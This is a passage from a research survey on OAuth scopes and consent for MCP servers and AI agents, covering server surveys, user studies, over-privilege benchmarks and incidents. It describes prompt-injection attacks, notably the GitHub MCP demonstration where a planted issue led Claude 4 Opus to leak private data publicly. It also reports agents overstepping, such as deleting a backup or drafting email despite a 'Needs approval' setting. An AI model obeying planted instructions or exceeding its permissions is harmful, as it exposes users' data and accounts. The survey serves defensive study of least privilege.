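Scopes matter only on servers that use OAuth, and published figures on how many do so differ widely. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30.45% of 7,973 live remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found it on 8.2% of 414 servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that 82.9% of 76 servers required some kind of authentication.

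| Survey | Where the servers came from | Servers counted | Share using OAuth | Share with any authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines that index internet-connected devices | 7,973 | 30.45% | 59.45% |
| Padilla | Eleven sources, including code sites, registries and scans, in July 2026 | 414 | 8.2% | No figure |
| Sohail | Two MCP registries, in June 2025 | 76 | No separate figure | 82.9% |

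The figures vary partly because the surveys use different definitions. Sohail counted a server as authenticated if it refused an outsider's request, whatever credential it required, so the figure to compare with 82.9% is 59.45%, not 30.45%. The remaining 91.8% of Padilla's servers lacked OAuth, but some may have accepted an API key.

Where a survey looks for servers matters more. Registries list servers that somebody wanted others to use, but internet scans also find servers that nobody meant to publish. Zhou and colleagues examined some of the open servers in their sample and found that most were tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

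Hosting has an even clearer effect. Sohail took 150 servers from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers, and all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 56 Smithery servers that were reachable, 53 required authentication, because Smithery places its own OAuth gateway in front of every server. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, ten required it. The overall figure of 82.9% therefore depends on how many servers came from each registry, and would have been about 72% with equal numbers of reachable servers. The result also suggests that many developers' servers use OAuth because the host chose it, not the developer, and the scopes at the gateway may have little to do with what the tools behind it can reach.

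The way servers were selected probably lowered Padilla's figure. Of 640 confirmed servers, the researcher actively tested 414, acting as an outsider without credentials. Servers that refuse outsiders are harder to test that way, so they may be underrepresented among the 414. Server turnover adds noise, since 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

None of the three surveys covers servers that run on the user's own computer. They also count a server as using OAuth based only on the first authorization. If a server accepts an API key from the AI application, the surveys would count it as not using OAuth, even if it holds a broad OAuth token for the user's mailbox.

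Older AI plugins used OAuth even less. Winterford and colleagues examined the published configuration files of third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. They found that 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and 5% supported OAuth.

### What the authentication tests covered

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers implemented OAuth. Their tests required servers that let any client register automatically, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers did. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no sign-in, seven that skipped the user's approval step and 573 that they couldn't test, 316 of them because of companies' access controls. This left 119 servers, about 5% of the OAuth servers.

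All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total. Of these servers, 81 (68%) also ran a second authorization with an outside service, so upstream scopes that the first request doesn't show may be common. But the sample covered only servers that accept unknown clients and sit outside company controls, and business servers may differ.

All nine flaw types give an attacker a way to get a login or a token. Some servers, for example, let an attacker register a client that sends the authorization code to the attacker's own address. Others accepted a code twice, or showed no page telling the user where the code would go. Excess scopes are not among the nine, so a server could pass every test while requesting full control of a mailbox, or fail most of them while requesting only modest scopes. But excess scopes make these flaws more harmful, because a stolen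 token gives the thief whatever access its scopes allow.

### The missing survey

As of early December 2026, no published survey appears to compare documented, requested and granted scopes across many MCP servers. Several studies whose titles suggest such a comparison measure other kinds of access.

- *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for abilities such as reading files or running commands, and recommends limits such as sharing only the folders a server requires.
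- *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) covers 2,562 MCP applications and counts the calls in their code that touch files, memory, the network or the operating system. The less popular applications tended to make more of the dangerous calls.
- *My Credentials, Please* (2026) works out which files each tool should be able to read, then tests whether the tool will return others. It deals with servers on the user's own machine.
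- *SkillScope* examines add-on skills, which package instructions and code for agents. Its researchers removed suspect actions one at a time and checked whether the task still succeeded. They confirmed unneeded or unauthorized actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%.

The skills study is the closest in approach, because it judges excess against a particular task. One of its examples is a skill that charts the user's working hours but also instructs the agent to send the report and details of the computer to someone on Telegram. However, an agent can abuse a file or a network connection without an OAuth token, and a server with no suspicious code can still hold a broader token than it needs. These findings show that developers of agent tools often allow more than a task needs, but they don't measure how often OAuth scopes are excessive.

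Authentication prevented Sohail's scanner from listing the tools of the 82.9% of servers that rejected it, so the servers with scopes worth comparing are the hardest to examine. Reading the granted scopes (G) also requires a person with an account at each service to complete the sign-in.

Part of this work could still be done at scale because some of the evidence is public. A program can fetch a server's published scope list without signing in. An AI model could then compare that list with the README, provided that researchers had it compare them in both directions, as Shi and colleagues did, and checked a sample by hand. This would cover D and the list that shapes R for perhaps thousands of servers.

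Data on the requests themselves would have to come from a smaller group of servers. Zhou and colleagues recorded the traffic of a real MCP client as it signed in to the 119 servers they studied, and such recordings could capture the scopes requested in both authorizations.

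## What people understand and can refuse at the consent screen

"The user agreed" can mean that someone pressed the button, understood the listed permissions, or expected what the program went on to do. An audit's consented scopes (C) record only the approval, and even a complete record of requests and tokens would not show what the person understood or expected. Researchers have to ask people about that, and most who have done so studied ordinary apps, not MCP servers.

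### Approving, understanding and expecting

The most detailed evidence about access that people had actually granted dates from 2021. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* surveyed 432 Google users, 214 of whom later installed a browser extension that read the list of apps connected to their accounts. The researchers asked the 143 who had at least one third-party app about up to three of their apps.

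| Answer about at least one app or permission | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| Could not recall authorizing the app | 33% |
| Did not know that the app had access to account data | 49% |
| Not confident of understanding a permission | 31% |
| Considered a permission unnecessary | 61% |

Participants did not reliably remember approving access. Of the 95 returning participants who had said in the first survey that they had never connected such an app or weren't sure, 52 had one connected. The typical app had been connected for 142 days, so some people may have understood the request and then forgotten it. About four in five rarely or never reviewed their connected apps, so forgotten access tended to stay in place. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it could still reach their account.

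People understand permission requests much better when somebody asks them to read the screen. *OAuthHub* showed 100 people in the US requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% recognized that the conventional requests gave full access to the calendar, mailbox or files concerned, and more than 40% said they would be unlikely to approve them. Narrowing the requests to the data each app needed cut the share unlikely to approve from 42.5% to 12% for Zoom and by more than half for the other two apps.

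These answers probably overstate how carefully people read in practice. The survey drew attention to the permissions by testing participants' understanding before asking whether they would approve, and nobody was in a hurry to use the app. The researchers were also testing their own system for narrowing requests. Still, the results show that the wording on a consent screen can be clear enough for most people to understand, so the low awareness in the Google survey probably has other causes, such as inattention and forgetting.

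People's choices also depend on when they see the permissions. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) asked 200 people how they would log in to a website, then showed them what data each login option would request. Many switched to a more private option. The permissions came from the `scope` parameter of the authorization request, so an MCP client could show them before opening the browser. Microsoft's marketplace showed full permission lists only after installation, so users could not compare them beforehand.

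### One approval for work nobody has planned yet

Someone who connects a photo-printing service knows what job it will do, but an agent's user approves the scopes before anyone knows which tools the model will call. That one approval covers every later call, so a person can understand each listed permission and still be surprised by the result. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent review one public GitHub issue and may authorize access to every repository the tool can reach.

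An approval can also affect people who never saw the consent screen. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls, regardless of who makes them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data with the chief's permissions and disclose it to colleagues who have no right to see it. The chief approved the agent's access to the data without being asked on any consent screen who could see the answers.

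In a chained authorization, the user may see two consent screens, one from the MCP server and one from the upstream service. In the invented Example Mail audit, the server's page read "Read your mail", and Google's page then listed permanent deletion. Each page described its own token accurately. But someone who has just read the first page has a reason to skim the second, which seems to repeat the question, and could miss the permission to delete mail. No published study appears to have tested people on two such screens in a row.

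The AI application can give the user another chance to refuse when the model calls a tool. According to Li and colleagues, the MCP specification requires applications to obtain consent before any tool runs, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) connected Claude and ChatGPT to a test Gmail account. In Claude, each permission could be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With drafting set to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They concluded that a model sometimes decides whether the user's prompt already implies permission, though they could not inspect the product's internals.

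ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every such action and had no setting for approving them in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could still reach Gmail. Users who grant two products the same scopes may therefore get quite different chances to refuse. Blocking a tool in the application leaves its scope in the token, so someone who steals the token could still use that scope.

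### Refusing part of a request

OAuth already lets an authorization server grant less than a client requests, so partial consent only requires a screen that offers it. *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs* (Dawes, 2018) announced that Google users would be able to grant or deny each permission separately. Adoption was slow, and a 2021 study found that Dropbox and Zoom still used all-or-nothing requests. *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022) describes one cloud administration tool with checkboxes and another that only let users approve or cancel.

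According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, separate permission checkboxes are now always enabled for apps registered since 2019. They appear when a request contains at least two scopes, at least one of which goes beyond basic identity. In November 2025, Google (2025) announced that it was extending the checkboxes to published web apps and add-ons built with Apps Script, its scripting platform, but only for new grants.

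Checkboxes let a user choose among the requested scopes but not replace a scope with a narrower one. Example Mail requested `https://mail.google.com/` and `contacts`. A user could decline `contacts` but could not reduce the full mail scope to `gmail.readonly`. To prevent permanent deletion, the user would have to refuse all access to mail, which would leave the server useless. Partial consent therefore works best when the developer splits the request into narrow scopes.

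In August 2026, Cloudflare, whose network and hosting services are reachable through an MCP server, began letting users decline some of the scopes an app requests. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez explain in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* that a developer marks some of an app's scopes as optional, and users can deselect those on the consent screen. All other scopes are required. The screen shows only the scopes in the current request, so someone asked for two of an app's four scopes sees two. The token carries only the scopes the user approved, so the app has to check which ones it received.

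MCP servers are the announcement's main example, because a server may request every permission an agent could use. But the developer decides which permissions users can refuse. In Cloudflare's sample configuration, `workers-scripts.write`, which covers changes to code that runs on Cloudflare's network, is required, while the read-only scope `zone.read` is optional. A required scope is one the developer considers necessary for the app to work, regardless of how much harm it could do. If the developer marks no scopes as optional, users must still accept all of them or reject the app.

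| | Cloudflare | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the user can decline | The app's developer | Google, which allows any scope beyond basic identity to be declined |
| Result of approving without changing anything | The app gets every requested scope | The app may get no data, if the boxes start empty |
| Main exception | Apps with no optional scopes | Apps that an organization has marked as trusted |

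Whether the boxes start ticked may matter more than the number of choices. CloudSponge, whose software imports address books, reported that users clicked Google's approval button without ticking the boxes, so the app received no contacts. An inattentive person grants too little on a screen like Google's but grants everything on Cloudflare's. Empty boxes are safer for the account, but they can make an app look broken, which gives developers a reason to ask for a single broad scope that needs no checkbox.

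InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* notes that GitHub also lets people reduce the access an app requests. According to Cloudflare (2026), its users have been able to choose which of their accounts an app can reach since April 2026, but a comparison of scope names would not show this limit.

### When a tool needs a declined scope

Cloudflare has applied optional scopes to its own API MCP server and to Wrangler, its command-line tool. If a tool call needs a scope the user declined, Cloudflare tells the user to authorize the client again and grant it. Until then the call should fail. InfoQ recommends that the agent stop cleanly instead of improvising, which is sensible because it may otherwise reach the same goal through a tool the user did allow.

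Google tells developers to turn off features that depend on a refused scope, and to ask again only when the user has clearly shown an intention to use one of them. This rule is easier to apply to an app with buttons than to an agent. If a user tells an agent to tidy an inbox and the model tries to delete messages, it is debatable whether the user has shown an intention to delete anything. An MCP client that follows the step-up procedure literally may also ask again for a declined scope when it requests a different one.

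When an MCP server uses its own token to reach an upstream service, refusing a scope on the server's consent page has an effect only if the server checks the token it issued to the client before using the upstream one. A reviewer can test this by declining a write scope on that page and then calling a tool that writes.

### Whether more choices lead to habitual approval

The main objection to finer consent is that people faced with more decisions stop reading and approve everything. Surveys of agent users support this general worry. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about the permission prompts agents show during work. About 48% reported reading the prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.

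Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be reasonable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence of harm, finding that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain an action's effect were a factor in 31. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval leads to problems.

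All this evidence concerns prompts that repeatedly interrupt work. A consent screen normally appears once per connection, so a few checkboxes there add much less repetition. And in one experiment, the people who received the most prompts made the best decisions. In that study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions belonged to the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages.

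| How participants controlled the agent | Average prompts | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Decided only the actions that a model referred to them | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

The group that decided every action allowed 94% of the required actions but also 40% of the actions nobody had asked for, so its members were distinguishing between requests, not approving or refusing by habit. They spent less than two and a half minutes making decisions, which is too short to show what happens after months of prompts. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with advance rules after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

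Yan's participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. A checkbox on a consent screen is also a rule set in advance, but it offers only "allow" and "never". Many people may therefore leave an optional scope selected because they expect to decide later, but whether they get that chance depends on the AI application.

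People may accept narrower permissions when the prompt spells them out. Li and colleagues built a system that offers limits such as "only this folder" instead of a general "always allow", and compared it with ordinary prompts in a study of 16 people. Participants gave lasting approval to the limited options 3.5 times as often as to the unlimited one. The study was small, and the researchers were testing their own design.

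On this evidence, fatigue is a good reason not to ask users to approve every call, but a weak reason not to offer a few optional scopes when they connect. Nobody appears to have compared an all-or-nothing consent screen with a screen of checkboxes for the same MCP server. Cloudflare counted more than a million authorizations between June and August 2026, so it could supply some of the missing data. It would be useful to know what share of users deselect anything when every box starts selected.

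### When an administrator agrees instead

In many organizations, an employee's consent matters little because an administrator has already decided. *Consent screens and the impact of administrative controls* (2024) explains that the screen a Google user sees depends partly on their organization's settings, and that some users see no screen at all. According to Google's guide, apps that an organization marks as trusted are exempt from the separate checkboxes, so an employee who wants help only with a calendar cannot decline such an app's access to mail.

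An administrator may be better able than individual users to judge a vendor, but has to choose one set of permissions for people with different jobs. Administrator and user consent can be combined. PropelAuth, which sells sign-in software for MCP servers, offers organization-level scopes and a consent screen where each user can decline optional scopes.

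## Experiments on agents that hold more permission than a task needs

Whether a user or an administrator approves a broad grant, its effect depends on the program that holds the token. An ordinary program calls only the methods in its code. If a photo-printing service has permission to delete photos but no code that deletes them, the photos are safe unless someone changes the code, breaks into the service or steals the token. An agent's model chooses each call as it works, and it can choose badly by mistake or because something it read misled it. The API accepts the call either way if the token allows it.

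### How a surplus scope reaches the agent

A model can use a scope only through a tool. The invented Example Mail server had permission to delete mail permanently, but no model could use that permission because neither of the server's tools deleted anything. Google's own mail server has tools for all four of its scopes, so someone who connects it just to summarize old threads also gives the model a way to send mail.

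Zhu and colleagues audited connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. The over-privileged ones resemble Example Mail, because their extra permissions covered operations that no advertised action needed. The experiments in this section instead concern the situation on Google's server, where the agent has working tools that its current task doesn't require.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a classic GitHub access token with the `repo` scope. The token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but not if the user then asks the same agent to fix a failing build, which takes write access. GitHub users create this kind of token themselves, without an OAuth request,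 but the agent still receives the excess permission as it would through OAuth.

Agents also overstep without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on ordinary tasks in 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the agent had to tidy a folder that held some junk files and the only backup of a set of passwords and keys. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took out-of-scope actions in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the agent software around it.

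On a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. These agents were using file and shell permissions, so the rates don't carry over to OAuth scopes, but people who connect a mail server rarely state such limits.

### Picking the more powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which measures how often a model chooses a tool with more privilege than the task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege, any one of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A low-privilege tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and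 notifications, while a high-privilege tool writes straight to the database and skips them.

The agent has five turns. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call works. The high-privilege tools always work. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried all three low-privilege ones.

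Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors caused much of this use. For example, GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two.

General safety training did not reliably lower the over-privileged rate. After training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored far better on a test of harmful behavior, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to update a manager's name isn't harmful, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to avoid using a database tool for the update.

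### Repeating the test

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had tested. Parkinson's team also recorded whether the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point, including after it had tried all the others.

| Model | Over-privileged, original test | Over-privileged, repeat | Used a high-privilege tool at any point, repeat | Finished without one, repeat |
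|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The count of six models above 30% is therefore fragile. Two of the six, DeepSeek and Llama, fell below 30% in the repeat, which left out two of the others. Parkinson and colleagues used a fixed tool order and partly different hosting, and they treat the comparison as only indicative. Llama's rate also dropped partly because it failed to finish, often calling a tool that didn't exist after an error.

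The official measure can also make a model look more restrained than it is. Kimi scored 18.0%, but it eventually used a high-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios, usually after each low-privilege tool had failed once. Whether that is a fault is debatable. A second attempt would have worked, but the model could not be sure of that, and some people would also try another route after three errors. Claude's rates were low because in most scenarios it tried the three low-privilege tools, reported the errors and stopped. As a result, it finished only 19.9% of the tasks.

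When the researchers removed the tool errors, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios. A larger Qwen model's rate fell from 63.4% on the official measure, which includes the errors, to 6.1%. The researchers did not run this check on the five models they accessed over the internet, including GPT-5.2 and Claude. At least for the small Qwen models, ToolPrivBench mostly measures how an agent reacts when every low-privilege tool fails and every high-privilege tool works. An agent whose tools rarely fail would probably overstep much less often.

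The errors in ToolPrivBench also differ from scope challenges, which specify the missing permission. ToolPrivBench has no such challenges, so it can't show whether a model that received one would ask for more access, look for another tool or give up.

Parkinson and colleagues then labeled each tool with its privilege, such as "write, cost 3/10". The labels cut the official rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on four models most of the reduction came from agents delaying their use of the powerful tool. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. On five of the eight models, agents finished fewer than a third of scenarios this way, even with the best combination.

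### Skills and tools in FORTIS

ToolPrivBench excludes scenarios whose wording makes the low-privilege tools look weak. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and makes broad options convenient, as they often are in real software. It covers email, online shopping and file management, and tests ten models on two decisions without running any tools.

- In the first, the model reads a request and chooses one of 20 skills, each with a short description. The correct answer is the skill with the lowest privilege that can do the job. There are 600 requests.
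- In the second, the model receives a skill, its full instructions and every tool in that area, and lists the calls it would make. The correct answer is a smallest set of low-privilege tools that stays within the skill. There are 1,543 requests.

The researchers ranked skills and tools on five privilege levels but did not show the levels to the models. For example, a model checking for unread mail can choose between a skill whose instructions list what the skill can't do, such as reading messages, and one advertised as having unrestricted access to all email operations.

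The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices. A failure is either an over-privileged answer or an empty or unreadable one. GPT-5.5 had one of the highest failure rates on skill choices, at 51.2%, but the breakdown by area shows that about 20.7 points of that were missing answers. It chose an over-privileged skill in about 30.5% of cases, the lowest share of the ten models.

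Tool choices are scored even more strictly, because any tool outside the reference answer counts as over-privileged, even a harmless extra lookup. In the shopping area, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time, while in email the same models matched it 29.6–55.0% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the low shopping scores to how much the shopping tools overlap. Scores that close to zero for every model could also mean that the reference answers are too narrow. The researchers checked 200 of the 2,143 requests by hand, and two reviewers agreed on 193.

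The wording of the request had the largest effect. Models failed on 3.3–16.7% of skill choices when the request made the required access fairly clear, and on 75.3–87.3% when it hinted at more access than the task needed. Some of the failures on vague requests may be reasonable readings of them. An agent that handles real mail will get plenty of vague requests, but nobody knows how many, so the benchmark's overall failure rates depend on the mix of requests its designers chose.

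FORTIS doesn't support a simple prediction about newer models either. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both decisions, while GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on both. Neither FORTIS nor ToolPrivBench covers the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

### One request, four credentials

These benchmarks measure what a model chooses, so they can't show how much harm a narrower token would have prevented. Attack tests that use only one set of credentials can't show this either. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connected four models to ten real MCP servers with 122 sensitive tools and planted misleading instructions in the models' work. The attacks succeeded in 84.80% of cases on average, with a rate of 90.55% when the agent decided each step as it went and 79.05% when it planned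 the whole job first. The researchers did not repeat the attacks with narrower credentials, so the figures show how easily the models were misled but don't measure the difference narrower scopes would have made.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two questions by treating harm as the product of two events. For a request *q* and a credential *p*,

H(q, p) = C(q) × E(q, p)

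C is 1 if the model made a request outside its task, and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the service carried out that request. The harm, H, is 1 only if both C and E are 1. A narrower credential can't change C once the model has made the request, but it can change E.

Comparing credentials in separate runs has a weakness, because the model may ask to delete a file in one run and to read it in the next. The method in this study, called paired replay, avoids this by reusing a single request:

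1. The model gets an ordinary task, such as summarizing a file, and opens the file, which contains a planted instruction to do something else.
2. The model makes its next request, and the test software records the action, the target and the details.
3. The software resets the simulated service and submits the identical request with each of four credentials.
4. If a credential blocks the request, the model gets one more turn, so that the researcher can see what it does next.

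One of the four credentials was a broad token with no limits on actions or targets. The other three allowed only the actions and targets the task needed. Of these, one was a plain scoped token, one also required proof that the sender held a secret key, and one relied on a separate program to check each request.

Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each one ten times on each of five small models that run on an ordinary computer. This produced 6,374 usable requests.

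| Model | Usable requests | Outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with each scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

The models made requests outside the task in about a third of cases, regardless of which credential they had. The broad token allowed 1,649 of those requests. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to scoping.

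The zeros were nearly guaranteed because Hagverdiyev defined harm as a request outside the task's authority, and the scoped credentials allowed exactly that authority. A nonzero result would have meant a bug in the checks. The more informative results are the 1,649 requests that a broad token would have allowed and the fact that the scoped credentials blocked none of the 2,463 tool requests within the tasks. The secret key and the separate checking program made no difference, but the scenarios did not include the thefts and other attacks that they guard against.

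The scopes in this experiment were also much finer than most OAuth scopes. They could limit an agent to reading one named file, while `gmail.readonly` would let a misled agent read the whole mailbox. The results therefore show what scoping can do when someone has matched it to the task, which a real consent screen seldom allows. Even a perfectly matched scope that permits a payment can't stop an agent from making the same legitimate payment twice, as happened in an earlier pilot.

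In their extra turn, blocked agents continued safely in 53.9–100% of cases, depending on the model, but "safely" could mean doing nothing, and Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished their tasks. A small follow-up used six tasks from AgentDojo, an established test environment for agents. The environment's attack check was triggered in 11 of 24 attacked runs with the broad token and in none of the 24 with a scoped token. The agent completed the task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs, so it was too weak to show whether scoping makes agents less useful.

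### Asking models to pick the grant

In both the benchmarks and the replay experiment, people decided in advance which permissions were right. An agent could also choose for itself which scopes to request. Xu tested six leading models on this, using real permissions from Google and Microsoft.

In one test, Xu used tasks with several minimal grants and gave the models only those grants to choose from. When the models saw only the permission names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations to each option, they picked the grant with the fewest 79.9% of the time.

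A second test gave models a mix of minimal and larger grants for 285 Microsoft Graph tasks and told them to choose the grant that added the least authority. The models' 1,708 choices were as follows.

| Result | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Grant was minimal | 99.0% |
| Grant had the fewest operations on offer | 74.1% |
| Grant was smallest on all four risk measures | 66.7% |
| Another option was at least as good on every measure and better on one | 22.1% |

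Xu used the same four measures to compare grants earlier. Some sets of options may not have contained a grant that was smallest on all four, so the 66.7% doesn't mean that a third of the choices were wrong. The 22.1% is stronger evidence of poor choices, since in those cases the model could have reduced at least one risk without increasing any of the others. Almost all of these choices would still get a full score on a benchmark that checks only whether a grant is minimal.

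The models' choices also varied between runs. Xu gave a model the same options five times, with some randomness in its answers, and it picked the same grant every time in 73.7% of the combinations of model and options. A person who lets a model choose its scopes could therefore get different grants for the same task.

Xu's 99.0% looks much better than the FORTIS results, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Xu told the models to minimize authority and offered them only grants that would work. The FORTIS prompts for choosing a skill did not mention privilege at all. Models may be able to recognize a larger grant when asked to, but not avoid it unprompted. The improvement that Parkinson and colleagues got from a simple instruction also suggests this.

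A real agent would also have to name the scopes itself, which is harder than choosing from a list. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models decided what permissions a task needed. They left out some that the task required and included others that were unnecessary or sensitive, so telling a model to be more cautious would not fully fix its requests.

### Testing a real mismatch

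No published experiment appears to start with a real server that requests an undocumented scope. ToolPrivBench and FORTIS use invented tools, and Hagverdiyev simulated the services. Zhang and colleagues used real servers but generated the tasks and attacks. Xu used real permission tables, but the agents never used the grants they chose.

Paired replay could be adapted to fill this gap. A researcher could take a server that an audit has flagged and get two tokens, one with the requested scopes (R) and one with the scopes that its documentation implies (D). The researcher would then submit each of the agent's requests with both tokens, on test accounts. The number of requests that succeed only with the first token would show how much the undocumented access adds. The undocumented power to delete mail on a server like Example Mail would add nothing to this number, but the number could be high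 for a server with a general-purpose tool that passes any request to the upstream service. In that case it would depend on the tasks the researcher chose, and logs of what people ask their agents to do would make that choice less arbitrary.

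## Incidents involving broad grants to AI tools

Unlike most of the experiments, public incidents involve live services and tokens that people approved. A well-documented case can show how a grant led to harm and how much, but not how often broad grants cause harm. Nobody counts the grants that never cause trouble, and companies mostly write about breaches they noticed and had to explain to customers.

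Four cases are documented well enough to compare. One is a demonstration against GitHub's MCP server, in which an agent misused access its user had given it. The other three are thefts from Salesloft, Context.ai and Composio, in which outsiders broke into a company that kept tokens for many customers. The main accounts of the GitHub, Salesloft and Context.ai cases don't list the tokens' scopes, so any estimate of what a narrower grant would have changed has to start from what the attackers reached.

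### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change code repositories, including their issues (bug reports and suggestions) and pull requests (proposed code changes). According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's own account, so the agent can access private repositories as well as public ones.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers at a Swiss security company used an AI tool's access to a GitHub account against the account's owner. They set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then connected it to Claude Desktop, so the account's owner had approved the connection. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, though the researchers noted that many people choose "Always Allow" and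 stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers who check each action can avoid the attack.

The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent copied information from the private repositories into a public pull request, including details of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

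No outsider held the account's token, so there was no access to revoke. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. It recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need and published a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces this rule, but the reasoning is sound even without the product.

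The task only required reading the issues of one public repository, which takes no permission to see private repositories or open pull requests. Removing either permission would have stopped this leak. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. A narrower grant prevents this kind of leak by removing one of the three.

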